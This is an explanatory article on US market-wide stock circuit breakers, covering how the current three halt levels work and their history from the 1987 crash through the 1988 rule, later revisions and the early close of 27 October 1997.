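# Market-wide stock circuit breakers at 7, 13 and 20 percent declines

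## How the three halt levels work

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in all US stocks, and in related options and futures, when a broad index falls by a set amount in one day. The present US rule has three levels, based on how far the S&P 500 falls below its previous close. A 7 percent fall (Level 1) stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall (Level 2) stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall (Level 3) stops it for the rest of the day. The exchanges introduced the first such rule in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, and adopted the present levels in 2012, after the "flash crash" of May 2010. Level 1 halts occurred four times in March 2020.

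The halts are meant to protect liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly and in quantity without moving the price much, rather than to keep prices up. The New York Stock Exchange reserves them for declines so severe that they "may exhaust market liquidity" (*Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ*, 2024). Much of that liquidity normally comes from market makers, firms that continuously quote one price at which they will buy a stock and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and profit from the difference. When prices drop fast, a market maker risks buying stock that will be worth less a second later, so it tends to quote smaller amounts, a wider gap between its two prices, or nothing. Sell orders then meet few buyers, and even a modest order can push the price a long way. A halt gives buyers time to arrive. The standing worry about halts is the magnet effect, in which an approaching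 trigger prompts selling that makes a halt more likely.

The S&P 500 is an index that combines the share prices of 500 large US companies into one number. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. S&P 500 futures let traders bet on the whole index, or insure against a fall in it, in a single trade. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. Stocks, options and futures respond to the same news and to each other, so a halt in only one would leave traders free to sell in the other two.

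### The rule

| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | From 9:30 a.m. up to and including 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt | Once a day |
| 2 | 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt | Once a day |
| 3 | 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | Ends the day's trading |

Each exchange has the same provisions in its own rulebook. A March 2026 filing by Cboe EDGX (2026), one of the smaller US stock exchanges, gives the exact boundaries. Only declines between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. count (all times are Eastern). On days when the market closes early, the cut-off for Levels 1 and 2 moves from 3:25 to 12:25 p.m. A halt applies to every listed stock, including those outside the S&P 500.

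Declines are measured from the previous day's close, not from the day's opening price or high. If the index rises 5 percent in the morning, it must then fall 11.4 percent from that peak to trigger a Level 1 halt. Three straight days of 6 percent losses would take nearly 17 percent off the market without a halt. Gains never trigger a halt, however large they are. The S&P 500 gained 9.3 percent on 13 March 2020, between two of that month's halts.

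After the halts of 2020, the exchanges formed a committee, with advisers from trading and investment firms, to review the rule at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The committee's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) compares the S&P 500, the index used to trigger the halts, with several alternatives. The Dow Jones Industrial Average covers only 30 companies, and the Nasdaq 100 leaves out stocks listed elsewhere. S&P 500 futures, or a fund that tracks the index, have the advantage of being traded directly, but the committee's practitioners objected to them for that reason. One large order can move the price of a single product away from the value of the stocks behind it, and they did not want such a move to halt the whole market. Using the index means the trigger depends on a number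 from a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices. The committee asked the company to set up a second, independent calculation as a backup.

### From the morning calculation to the reopening

Securities information processors, or SIPs, collect quotes and trades from all the exchanges and publish them as a combined feed. One of them, the CTA SIP, runs the circuit breaker. According to the MWCB Working Group, it calculates the three trigger values from the S&P 500's previous close and sends them to its subscribers at 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00, so traders know them before the market opens.

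From 9:30 a.m., the CTA SIP receives a new value of the index every second. If a value is 7 percent or more below the previous close, the software automatically sends a "Breach Level 1" message.

Trading stops only after the primary listing exchanges act on the breach message. Every US stock has a primary listing exchange, usually NYSE or Nasdaq, which is responsible for it even though a dozen or more other venues may trade it. When the breach message arrives, the primary exchanges send a halt message for each of their securities, more than 9,000 of them in March 2020, and all the other venues must honour it. The options exchanges stop trading when they receive these halt messages. NYSE cancels any options trade made after the halt begins.

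Stock-index futures are less closely synchronized with the halts. They trade mainly at CME, the Chicago exchange group, which in 2020 did not take the stock market's data feed. When a halt looks likely, NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. In 2020, CME staff on that call stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after each breach. Since October 2020, CME has resumed futures trading after 10 minutes, five minutes before stocks, so that traders can settle on a rough price for the whole market before pricing each company.

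Stocks return through a reopening auction, which matches the buy and sell orders that have accumulated and sets the first price after the halt. Fifteen minutes is therefore a minimum, and stocks do not all reopen at the same moment. On NYSE, a designated market maker, the firm assigned to a stock, runs the auction electronically or, in difficult conditions, by hand, which can take longer. Nasdaq uses an automatic check, described in its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*, that sets a collar 5 percent either side of the stock's last price. If a stock last sold at $100, the collar runs from $95 to $105. If the orders in the auction then point to a price of $93, Nasdaq extends the halt by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the collar to $90, leaving the top unchanged. It does the same if too many orders to trade at any price remain unmatched on one side. The process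 repeats until the auction produces a price inside the collar.

Other exchanges may start trading a stock if its primary exchange has not reopened it 15 minutes after the halt ends. In practice, they wait for the single-stock price limits, which appear only after the primary exchange's auction.

Market-wide halts are rare, so the mechanism needs regular testing. Under Cboe EDGX's rule text, designated trading firms must take part in at least one industry-wide test a year and attest that they were able to, or tried to, receive the halt and resume messages and send orders afterwards. The exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any real halt. They must also consider whether the rule needs changing after any market decline of more than 5 percent, even if it doesn't trigger a halt.

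### An invented day

If the S&P 500 closes at 7,000, the next trading day's trigger values are 6,510 for Level 1, 6,090 for Level 2 and 5,600 for Level 3.

At 10:00 a.m. the index falls to 6,510, which triggers a Level 1 halt in stock and options trading. Futures trading also halts, perhaps a minute later, and resumes at about 10:10. Reopening auctions begin at 10:15, and most stocks are trading again soon after.

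The index climbs to 6,700 and falls back to 6,510 before noon. Trading continues because each level can halt the market only once a day, and Level 1 has already been used. The reference value is still yesterday's 7,000, not the reopening price, so the next halt can come only at 6,090. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2020) told clients during the March 2020 halts that after a Level 1 halt, the index can move anywhere between 7 and 12.99 percent down without stopping the market again.

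At 3:30 p.m. the index reaches 6,090, down 13 percent. Trading again continues, this time because it is too late in the day for a 13 percent decline to trigger a halt. If the index had fallen that far at 3:20, the market would have halted until 3:35. The cut-off makes sense because a 15-minute halt from 3:30 would end at 3:45, and NYSE runs no reopening auctions after 3:50. Any stock still halted then stays halted until the closing auction at 4:00, so a late halt could easily become an early close for much of the market.

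At 3:40 the index hits 5,600, down 20 percent, and the market closes for the day. Level 3 has no cut-off time, and it can take effect even though Level 2 never produced a halt, because each level depends only on the size of the fall. Between 3:25 and 4:00 no 15-minute pause is available, so the only possible market-wide halt is one that closes the market for the day.

Each stock's official closing price is now its last sale before the halt. The ordinary levels apply again the next day, measured from the new close. If the index finished at 5,600, the levels would be 5,208, 4,872 and 4,480.

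### Single-stock pauses and discretionary closures

A separate rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, can pause trading in individual US stocks even when the overall market is calm. It bars trades outside price bands set around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are 5 percent either side of that average for larger stocks and 10 percent for most others, according to *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*. If trading cannot get back inside the bands within 15 seconds, the stock pauses for five minutes, according to Nasdaq's *Limit Up-Limit Down*.

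Unlike the market-wide breakers, Limit Up-Limit Down applies to rises as well as falls, and its bands move with the stock's price during the day, while the market-wide levels stay fixed all day. A stock can therefore lose 20 percent without a pause if it falls steadily, but a 6 percent drop within a few seconds may trigger one immediately. If a stock is already individually halted when a Level 1 halt begins, Nasdaq keeps the individual halt in force, and the stock may stay closed after the rest of the market has reopened.

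The SEC can also stop trading without a preset trigger. It can suspend a single security for up to 10 business days. It can suspend all trading on the exchanges for up to 90 calendar days if it believes the public interest and investor protection require it, provided it notifies the President and the President does not object. The exchanges can also close on their own authority, though they normally consult the SEC first. Shearman & Sterling found that such closures in a crisis have been rare. It cites the four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and two days for Hurricane Sandy, neither of which was a response to falling prices as such. The circuit breaker rule expressly leaves each exchange free to halt trading on other grounds.

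### Hours of cover and overnight trading

The levels and hours of the market-wide rule have not changed since 2012. Cboe EDGX's March 2026 filing moved the provisions within its rulebook but retained them "without modification". The amount of trading that the rule does not cover did change in 2026.

For years the exchanges opened at 4:00 a.m. and closed at 8:00 p.m., with the circuit breaker active only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to add a session from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2026), and it has let other exchanges do much the same. The exchanges chose to start on the night of Sunday 6 December 2026. The trading day now lasts 23 hours, with an hour's break for maintenance. The circuit breaker covers six and a half of those hours, or 28 percent of the trading day,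 down from 41 percent under the old schedule.

Overnight trades made up only 0.8 percent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to a J.P. Morgan figure reported in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). That was up from 0.1 percent in 2021. Prices jump most easily when trading is thin, and the exchanges added a safeguard for this.

That safeguard works stock by stock. Under SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock has a fixed price band for the night. The floor is 20 percent below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the ceiling is 20 percent above the higher. A stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $90 before that cutoff could trade between $72 and $120. Trades below the floor are prohibited, but hitting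 it doesn't trigger an automatic pause. The primary exchange may choose to halt the stock until the night session ends. The exchanges call this a first phase. In their letter to the SEC, LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), they promise to study the data and then propose something closer to the moving bands used during the day.

These bands end at 4:00 a.m. because companies often publish their results before the opening bell, and the exchanges wanted prices to be free to respond. Neither single-stock price bands nor market-wide halt levels apply from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. or from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m., according to the schedule in UTP SIP's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026).

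Outside US trading hours, S&P 500 futures have a market-wide limit that restricts prices instead of halting trading. The futures go limit-down when they fall 7 percent, meaning nobody may trade below that price, though trading can continue at or above it if buyers appear. CME widened this limit from 5 percent in October 2020 to match Level 1.

Stocks could therefore fall a long way overnight without a market-wide halt. The fall would still count in the morning, because declines are measured from the previous afternoon's close. If bad news at midnight cut share prices by 8 percent and they stayed there, the index would cross the Level 1 trigger within minutes of the 9:30 open, as its member stocks began trading, and the whole market would halt.

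The longer trading day also makes it unclear when stocks would reopen after a Level 3 halt. Under Nasdaq's guide, they resume trading at 4:00 a.m. the next day, which suited a market that was shut all night. But the next session now begins at 9:00 p.m. the same evening, and the data processor for Nasdaq-listed stocks carries an unlifted halt into that session. Unless the exchanges decide beforehand when to reopen, a market that closed at 3:40 p.m. could reopen that night or stay shut until morning, depending on when they send the message to resume.

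## The 1987 crash and the first halt rules

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, then the most widely followed measure of US share prices, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 percent. US exchanges had no common rule for halting trading when prices fell, but trading still stopped in some places that Monday and Tuesday, for reasons ranging from jammed printers to a lack of buyers. The first market-wide halt rule came a year later and was a response more to those stoppages than to the fall itself.

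The fullest account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed in November 1987 and the investment banker Nicholas Brady led. Its report is usually called the Brady report.

### How the selling built up

Prices began to slide on Wednesday 14 October, after poor US trade figures and a bill in Congress to end tax breaks on corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market had lost about 10 percent. According to the task force, a strategy called portfolio insurance did much to turn that slide into a crash. Pension funds using it followed a computer model, selling as prices fell and buying as they rose, so that they would be largely in cash before their losses grew too big. Most of these funds sold S&P 500 futures, which was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of separate stocks.

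A typical model called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall. Funds using the strategy held between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock, so even at the lower figure, their models called for at least $12 billion of sales by Friday evening. They had sold less than $4 billion. That left at least $8 billion still to sell when the market opened on Monday, and other traders could work this out and sell first.

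Index arbitrage spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. When futures on an index cost less than the stocks in it, an arbitrageur buys the futures, sells the stocks and keeps the difference. This normally holds the two prices together. On 19 October it also meant that a pension fund's sale of futures could soon lead to sales of stock.

### Monday 19 October

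At the 9:30 opening, 187 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, 8 percent of its list, did not begin trading. The specialists, the dealers who each ran the market in particular stocks, had far more orders to sell than to buy. The published indexes still used Friday's prices for the unopened stocks, so the indexes were too high and futures appeared to trade at a record discount to them. Arbitrageurs sold stock to exploit the gap, though part of it came only from the outdated prices. When the delayed stocks opened much lower, the arbitrageurs hurried to buy futures, and the market rallied for an hour.

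Trading systems also failed. Traders sent orders for 396 million shares through DOT, the exchange's electronic order system, and at times the printers on the trading floor could not keep up. Some orders went through at prices far from those their senders had seen. Quotes and trades were often reported late, according to a staff study for the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). On Nasdaq, then a network of dealers connected by computer and telephone, the automatic systems for small orders could not trade a typical leading stock for 43 percent of Monday and 53 percent of Tuesday, and some dealers stopped answering the phone.

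Talk of a closure may then have made the crash worse. SEC chairman David Ruder told reporters on Monday that a shutdown was possible, a remark that unnerved traders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Received Call From SEC Warning That Halt Was Minutes Away*. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow had fallen to 1,950, with the last 100 points lost after reports that the New York exchange might close. Pension funds were selling heavily in the same hours, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

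After 2:00 many arbitrageurs no longer trusted DOT to carry out their trades and withdrew. This briefly eased the pressure on stocks, but it also removed buyers from the futures market. Futures sank to 20 index points below the stocks, and potential stock buyers took the gap as a sign that prices would fall further. The Dow fell almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738.

### Tuesday 20 October

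The Dow ended Tuesday 102 points higher, but the task force judged that the financial system came closest to breakdown around midday. The Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply cash, and the Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. The buying then ran out, and futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400 when the Dow was above 1,700. The New York exchange had barred its member firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account, which kept away many of the traders who would normally have bought such cheap futures.

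A series of unplanned trading halts followed, caused by overload, a lack of buyers or one exchange acting alone. The New York exchange halted 175 stocks that day. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11:45 because its rules required at least 80 percent of the stocks in an index to be open before options on that index could trade. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, or CME, suspended S&P 500 futures because of the halts in individual stocks and a rumour that the New York exchange was about to close.

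The New York Stock Exchange did not close, but accounts differ on how near it came. Charles Henry, president of the options exchange, told Congress that an SEC employee had phoned to say New York would shut in three to four minutes, and that the CME had received a similar call. An unnamed SEC official confirmed this to the Los Angeles Times, but Richard Grasso of the New York exchange denied it. Henry said the call came at about 12:30, after the CME had stopped trading, so it may not explain the CME's decision.

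While futures trading was halted, the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures reopened just after 1:00, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in the next half hour. It began a lasting recovery only after several large companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

Meanwhile, traders worried that they would not receive their money. A clearing house collects from traders who have lost and pays those who have gained, so if it fails, even those with gains may go unpaid. On Monday the CME's clearing house and its counterpart for options together called for $3 billion from member firms, but under their rules they could not pay it out the same day. On Tuesday two large firms waited until after 3:00 p.m., many hours later than usual, for $1.5 billion that the CME's clearing house owed them. False rumours that the clearing house was failing drove buyers away from futures, and banks grew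 reluctant to lend to firms that might have been exposed.

### The Brady report's case for planned halts

The task force began its argument with the limits of liquidity. At the start of Monday, the New York specialists had at most $3 billion to buy stock, while the portfolio insurance models required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion within a few days. Investors who buy because a price looks low could have filled the gap, but they do not trade by formula and need time to study what they are buying. If prices fall fast enough, these investors arrive too late and trading breaks down. The task force therefore saw a choice between halts designed in advance and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

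The task force expected planned halts to help in three ways. Firms would have time to settle their debts and check that their trading partners were solvent. Exchanges could publicise the surplus of sell orders to attract buyers. Large investors would know beforehand that they could not count on selling everything during a crash, so fewer would adopt strategies that depended on it. This last effect could help even if no halt ever took place. The task force conceded that halts might trap investors who wanted to sell and might interfere with hedging (trades that protect against losses elsewhere).

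It also insisted that the halts cover stocks, options and futures together, as they do today.

The claim that markets will stop anyway fits Tuesday much better than Monday. On Monday, all but 25 New York stocks were trading by noon, and futures traded all day. The task force itself found the suspensions surprisingly limited, given the pressure. Trading in options and on Nasdaq was disrupted far more.

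There is even less evidence that a coordinated halt would have calmed prices. Stocks did rally while futures were shut on Tuesday, but that halt covered only one market, and the relief ended when futures reopened. The task force said the closure helped by cutting off most of the portfolio insurers, removing a cheap alternative to buying stock and taking an alarming price off traders' screens. If so, a halt in one market can help another while hurting people stuck in the first. That is a good reason to coordinate halts, but we can learn little from it about what happens when all markets stop at once.

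### The critics in Chicago and Washington

The CME's own inquiry, led by the University of Chicago economist Merton Miller, reported in December 1987, before the Brady report. Miller denied that the crash had started in Chicago and spread to New York. He told reporters that a wave of selling had hit both markets at the same moment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Index Futures Did Not Cause Crash, Panel Says*. The inquiry recommended no changes in trading procedures for the time being. Chicago did accept some limits, however. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, told Congress in March 1988 that futures exchanges were already introducing circuit breakers and that its existing legal powers were adequate.

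In *The Brady Report* (1988), Christopher Culp, a policy analyst in Washington, used the inquiry's findings to defend the futures market. He noted that no clearing member had defaulted and that buyers in Chicago had absorbed some 27,000 futures contracts on Monday, equivalent to 14 percent of the day's share volume in New York. The Brady figures partly support his case. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, and index arbitrage passed only $1.7 billion of that selling on to the stock market. But futures prices fell 29 percent while Chicago absorbed the rest, and the task force blamed those prices for scaring off stock buyers.

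Culp's own argument against halts was that they only delay losses, since prices will eventually reach the same level anyway, and leave investors uncertain in the meantime. His example was Hong Kong, which closed its stock exchange for a week and had the heaviest losses of any market when it reopened. He wanted "surge protectors" instead, meaning better technology and more capital, so that markets could keep trading under stress.

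Hong Kong is a poor test of the Brady proposal because its exchange chose to close in the middle of the crisis and stayed closed for a week, whereas the task force wanted halts that everyone knew about beforehand. The case for more capacity is stronger, since slow printers and overloaded systems caused much of the chaos, but more capacity doesn't fix a shortage of buyers.

The SEC also opposed an automatic rule at first. In *Testimony of David S. Ruder Concerning the October Market Break*, Ruder (1988) told a Senate committee on 17 March that market-wide limits might be too high to have any effect, or so low that they disrupted trading needlessly. He said they might also produce a magnet effect, and he preferred to leave any closure to judgement on the day.

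Relying on judgement on the day worked poorly in October 1987. Ruder's remark about a possible shutdown had unsettled the market, and on Tuesday the exchanges had been acting on rumours about one another. With a published trigger, traders would not have had to guess when trading might stop, but they would also have known exactly how much further prices could fall before they lost the chance to sell. Much of the later dispute about circuit breakers is over which of these effects is larger.

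### The rule of 1988

The day after Ruder's testimony, President Reagan set up the Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. By May its members, including Ruder, had agreed on coordinated halts. In *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould*, Gould (1988), the Treasury's under secretary for finance, told a House committee that planned halts were meant to replace ad hoc ones without making stoppages more frequent overall. He said narrow limits that kept shutting the market would be self-defeating.

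The exchanges adopted the group's proposal in October 1988. Trading in stocks, options and stock-index futures would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent at the time) below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19 percent). Based on closing prices, the Dow had lost 12 percent or more in a day only twice since the early 1920s, on 28 October 1929 and 19 October 1987. Because such declines were so rare, the triggers largely addressed Ruder's worry about needless disruption.

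If the Dow hit the 250-point trigger between 3:00 and 3:30 p.m., or the 400-point trigger between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., the exchanges could use a shortened procedure to reopen before the end of the day or at least to set closing prices. When the SEC approved the rule, it stressed that the rule was not an attempt to keep prices from reaching new levels.

Had the rule been in force during the crash that inspired it, it would have halted trading on Monday but not on Tuesday, when the task force thought breakdown was closest. The Dow closed at about 2,246 on Friday 16 October, so the Monday triggers would have been 1,996 and 1,846. Prices fell below 1,996 before 2:00 p.m., which would have brought an hour's halt, and below 1,846 in the final hour, which would have ended trading for the day. The first halt might have changed everything after it. On Tuesday, the Dow's low was 1,708.70, only about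 30 points below Monday's close. Prices had dropped more than 11 percent from their morning level, but the rule, like the present one, counted only the fall from the previous close.

### The fall of 13 October 1989

The first serious test came within a year. On Friday 13 October 1989 the Dow fell 190.58 points, or 6.91 percent, with 87 percent of the drop in the last 90 minutes of trading. That left it 59 points short of a market-wide halt. On Monday it fell another 63 points in the first 40 minutes but ended the day up 88 points.

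*10 Years After*, a later review by SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora, found that the exchanges' systems worked much better than in 1987, with only minor delays, and that the clearing houses handled the extra volume without difficulty. But Nasdaq's small-order system shut down for a while on the Monday, and Nasdaq dealers again withdrew from many stocks, though only about half as many as in 1987.

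The stock market thus got through a fall of almost 7 percent without a general halt, probably in part because of stronger systems. However, this was a mild test, since the fall was less than a third the size of the 1987 decline.

Coordination between markets worked less well. Trading halts made most index options unavailable late on Friday afternoon, while stocks kept trading. The options exchanges could choose to halt trading when S&P 500 futures fell by 12 index points, the CME's first price limit for the day. SEC staff later asked them to consider a fixed limit or an automatic halt instead. The 1988 rule had replaced ad hoc halts only for declines of 250 points or more, so each exchange still decided whether to halt trading for smaller declines.

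### How a rising Dow shrank the triggers

By October 1989 the triggers were already tighter than their designers had intended, because they were fixed in points and the Dow had risen. The 250-point trigger equaled a 12 percent decline in October 1988, when the Dow was near 2,100, but a 9 percent decline a year later, when it was near 2,760.

The Working Group foresaw this in 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers close to 12 and 20 percent. But the exchanges left them at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years, while the Dow almost tripled. The Dow levels in the table below are approximate, and most are calculated from percentages published by regulators.

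| Date | Dow, roughly | Lower trigger | Upper trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 2,100 | 250 points = 12 percent | 400 points = 19 percent |
| October 1989 | 2,760 | 250 points = 9.1 percent | 400 points = 14.5 percent |
| July 1996 | 5,550 | 250 points = 4.5 percent | 400 points = 7 percent |
| Autumn 1996 | 6,100 | 250 points = 4.1 percent | 400 points = 6.6 percent |
| Same Dow level, with the triggers of January 1997 | 6,100 | 350 points = 5.7 percent | 550 points = 9 percent |

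By 1996, the halts designed for a crash like that of 1987 could be triggered by a much smaller fall. A repeat of the 6.91 percent fall of 1989 would have taken 383 points off the Dow in July 1996, enough to trigger one halt and almost enough to trigger the other. By that autumn, the same percentage fall would have been about 420 points, enough to trigger both halts.

The SEC and the CFTC had been uneasy about the rule since 1995. In July 1996 they approved its first significant changes, which cut the one-hour halt to 30 minutes and the two-hour halt to one hour. The changes also removed the shortened reopening procedure for late falls. Shorter halts reduced the harm from a needless stop but did not make one less likely. A 400-point fall after 3:00 p.m. would still end the day's trading, as under the 1988 rule.

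In July the two agencies also urged the exchanges to raise the triggers. That autumn the SEC pressed them again, this time "strongly", to agree on new levels as soon as possible, so that only declines of historic proportions would stop trading. The Los Angeles Times noted in *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* that neither halt had ever taken place.

In January 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. These were still well below the original design, since 12 percent of a Dow at 6,100 would have been 732 points. The SEC accepted the new triggers as a substantial improvement but maintained that they should be higher. Both agencies said they would work with the exchanges on a procedure for yearly reviews.

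Changing the triggers probably took so long partly because of the coordination that the Brady report had called for. Stock, options and futures exchanges all had to agree on the same numbers and file matching rule changes with two regulators, which kept asking for a consensus instead of setting the levels themselves. The triggers had also never gone off, so leaving them alone had harmed nobody, and this probably added to the delay.

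The trigger for a smaller New York rule, the "sidecar", also became outdated, but the market did reach it. The rule held computer-driven baskets of orders in a separate file for five minutes when S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. The exchange chose 12 points in 1988 to match the CME's first price limit. The CME later widened its limit to 15 points and then to 25, but New York kept the sidecar at 12. In 1997 alone, it took effect 37 times, according to the Working Group's staff. It never revealed an imbalance large enough to justify halting a stock.

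The Dow kept rising after January 1997, and because the new triggers were fixed in points, each gain made them smaller in percentage terms. The market-wide rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, after a 350-point fall of only 4.5 percent.

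## 27 October 1997: the day the market closed early

On Monday 27 October 1997, the market-wide circuit breakers halted trading twice. The first halt began at 2:36 p.m. and lasted 30 minutes. The second began at 3:30 and was meant to last an hour, but the trading day ended at 4:00, so US stocks, options and stock-index futures stayed shut until the usual opening time on Tuesday. Government staff later concluded that neither halt had been necessary, and within six months the exchanges had replaced the triggers.

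### From Hong Kong to the first halt

The fullest account of the day is *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by the SEC's staff. It begins with a long boom in which the Dow rose more than 20 percent in both 1995 and 1996, and another 28 percent in 1997 by its peak on 6 August. A currency crisis that started in Thailand had already pulled down several smaller Asian stock markets, but had little effect in New York.

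That changed when the crisis reached Hong Kong. On Thursday 23 October, short-term interest rates there rose sharply as the authorities defended the currency's fixed rate against the US dollar, and Hong Kong's main share index fell 10.4 percent. The Dow lost 2.3 percent the same day and 1.7 percent on Friday. Investors feared that slumps in Asia and Latin America would cut the profits of US companies, whose shares were already expensive by past standards. The Dow closed at 7,715 on Friday, so Monday's triggers were about 7,365 (350 points down) and 7,165 (550 points down).

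Hong Kong fell another 5.8 percent before New York opened on Monday, but the morning there was fairly ordinary. At its worst the Dow was down 2.4 percent, and it had fallen further on six other days in 1997. Buyers came in on the dips. Selling picked up around 1:00 p.m., and at 1:59 the Dow was within seven points of the first trigger. It then recovered 70 points in 11 minutes, slid again, and crossed the trigger at 2:36, down 4.5 percent. Liu (1997) reported that evening in *Dow's drop sparks curbs* that some traders cheered when the halt came.

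Most firms spent the half-hour halt waiting. With less than an hour of trading left after the halt and only 200 points to the second trigger, most traders assumed the market would reach it and close for the day. Clients who had been selling earlier told a few firms to sell faster once trading resumed.

### The last 24 minutes

Stocks reopened at 3:06, and for three minutes the Dow hardly moved. S&P 500 futures resumed at about 3:07, as soon as stocks making up half the value of the index were trading. At around 3:10 the futures began to fall, losing 15 points in eight minutes. Stock traders took the drop as a sign that the second trigger was close, and many who had bought when prices dipped earlier in the day held back. At 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points and trading stopped.

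The Dow closed at 7,161.15, down 554.26 points, or 7.18 percent. This was a record point loss but only the tenth-largest percentage loss since 1915. CNNfn's *U.S. stocks whipped by losses* (1997) put the loss in market value at more than $663 billion.

Other countries' markets traded before New York reopened. On Tuesday Hong Kong fell 13.7 percent and Tokyo 4.3 percent, and London was at one point down 9.5 percent. New York opened lower too, and by 10:06 a.m. the Dow had lost another 188 points, or 2.6 percent. But by 10:25 it had risen above Monday's close, and it ended the day up 337 points, or 4.7 percent, recovering about three-fifths of Monday's loss. The New York exchange traded a record 1.2 billion shares.

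The market had fallen and rebounded in much the same way in October 1989, without a market-wide halt. The early close in 1997 may therefore have neither pushed prices too low nor caused the rebound by giving investors the night to calm down.

### The comparison with 23 October

Two days after the fall, senators asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets how well the halts had worked. Its staff answered in August 1998, and SEC staff published a longer study a month later. The two studies share most of their data and reach nearly the same conclusions, so they amount to one body of evidence.

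SEC staff examined trading records for the 30 Dow stocks and the ten largest Nasdaq stocks, and interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and three mutual fund groups. They chose Thursday 23 October as a control day because it was recent enough that the same stocks traded at similar prices, and because prices also fell that day, though only a third as much.

They divided Monday into three periods and measured how fast S&P 500 stocks fell in each. They also measured the effective spread, which is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes. This spread is what traders pay to deal immediately, and it rises as liquidity falls.

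| Period | Fall per minute, 27 October | Effective spread, 27 October | Effective spread, 23 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01 percent | 10.6 cents a share | 11.5 cents a share |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03 percent | 12.9 cents a share | 8.9 cents a share |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10 percent | 18.1 cents a share | 9.7 cents a share |

In the last 24 minutes of trading, prices fell ten times as fast as in the morning, and the cost of trading immediately was nearly twice what it was at the same time on the control day.

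Liquidity had become expensive but was still available. More shares traded at each bid price before it fell than earlier in the day. The New York specialists bought more than they sold, and their net buying grew as prices fell. Nasdaq's market makers were also net buyers in those 24 minutes, but by only $78 million on purchases of $1.39 billion.

The reopening after the first halt went smoothly. According to the Working Group's staff, half of the S&P 500 stocks listed in New York were trading within two minutes and 90 percent within seven. At the ordinary morning opening on 23 October, reaching those proportions had taken six and 14 minutes. Some of the difference is to be expected, because orders had built up for only half an hour rather than overnight. Still, the exchange found large surpluses of buy or sell orders in only a few stocks, which the staff took as further evidence that there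 had been little for the halt to fix.

### Whether the triggers drew prices down

The Working Group's staff found "no clear" magnet effect before the first halt, and SEC staff called the evidence mixed. There was some reason to suspect one, because prices fell three times as fast in the early afternoon as in the morning, several firms said earlier buyers had pulled back as the trigger approached, and a few said institutions had sold more heavily to finish trading before the halt.

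The staff pointed to the rebound at 1:59 as evidence against this. If a nearby trigger reliably drew prices down, it should have done so when the market was only seven points away. The fall also did not get steadily faster on the second approach. The sharpest one-minute drop came at about 2:16, some 20 minutes before the halt, and the decline eased at 2:20 and again at 2:34.

The volume figures weaken their remaining argument, which was that traders rushing to sell would have caused a surge in volume and that none took place. SEC staff compared 17.7 million shares traded on the New York exchange between 2:30 and 2:36 with 18.4 million in the preceding ten minutes, but the first figure covers only six minutes, so trading per minute rose by about 60 percent. Their data on computer-driven trading imply a similar pace between 1:50 and 2:00, when the Dow first neared the trigger. Volume is heavy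 in any steep fall, so this doesn't establish a magnet effect, but it removes one reason to doubt it.

The case for a magnet effect is stronger for the second trigger. Virtually every firm interviewed said the effect was strong, and the speed of the fall and the wider spreads fit that view. A plausible mechanism is that selling moved from stocks to futures. Futures trades went through faster than trades in baskets of stocks, which mattered with so little time left, and at least one active firm moved all its remaining hedging to futures after 3:07. If others did the same, the prospect of an early close would have concentrated selling in the market that everyone was watching for a signal.

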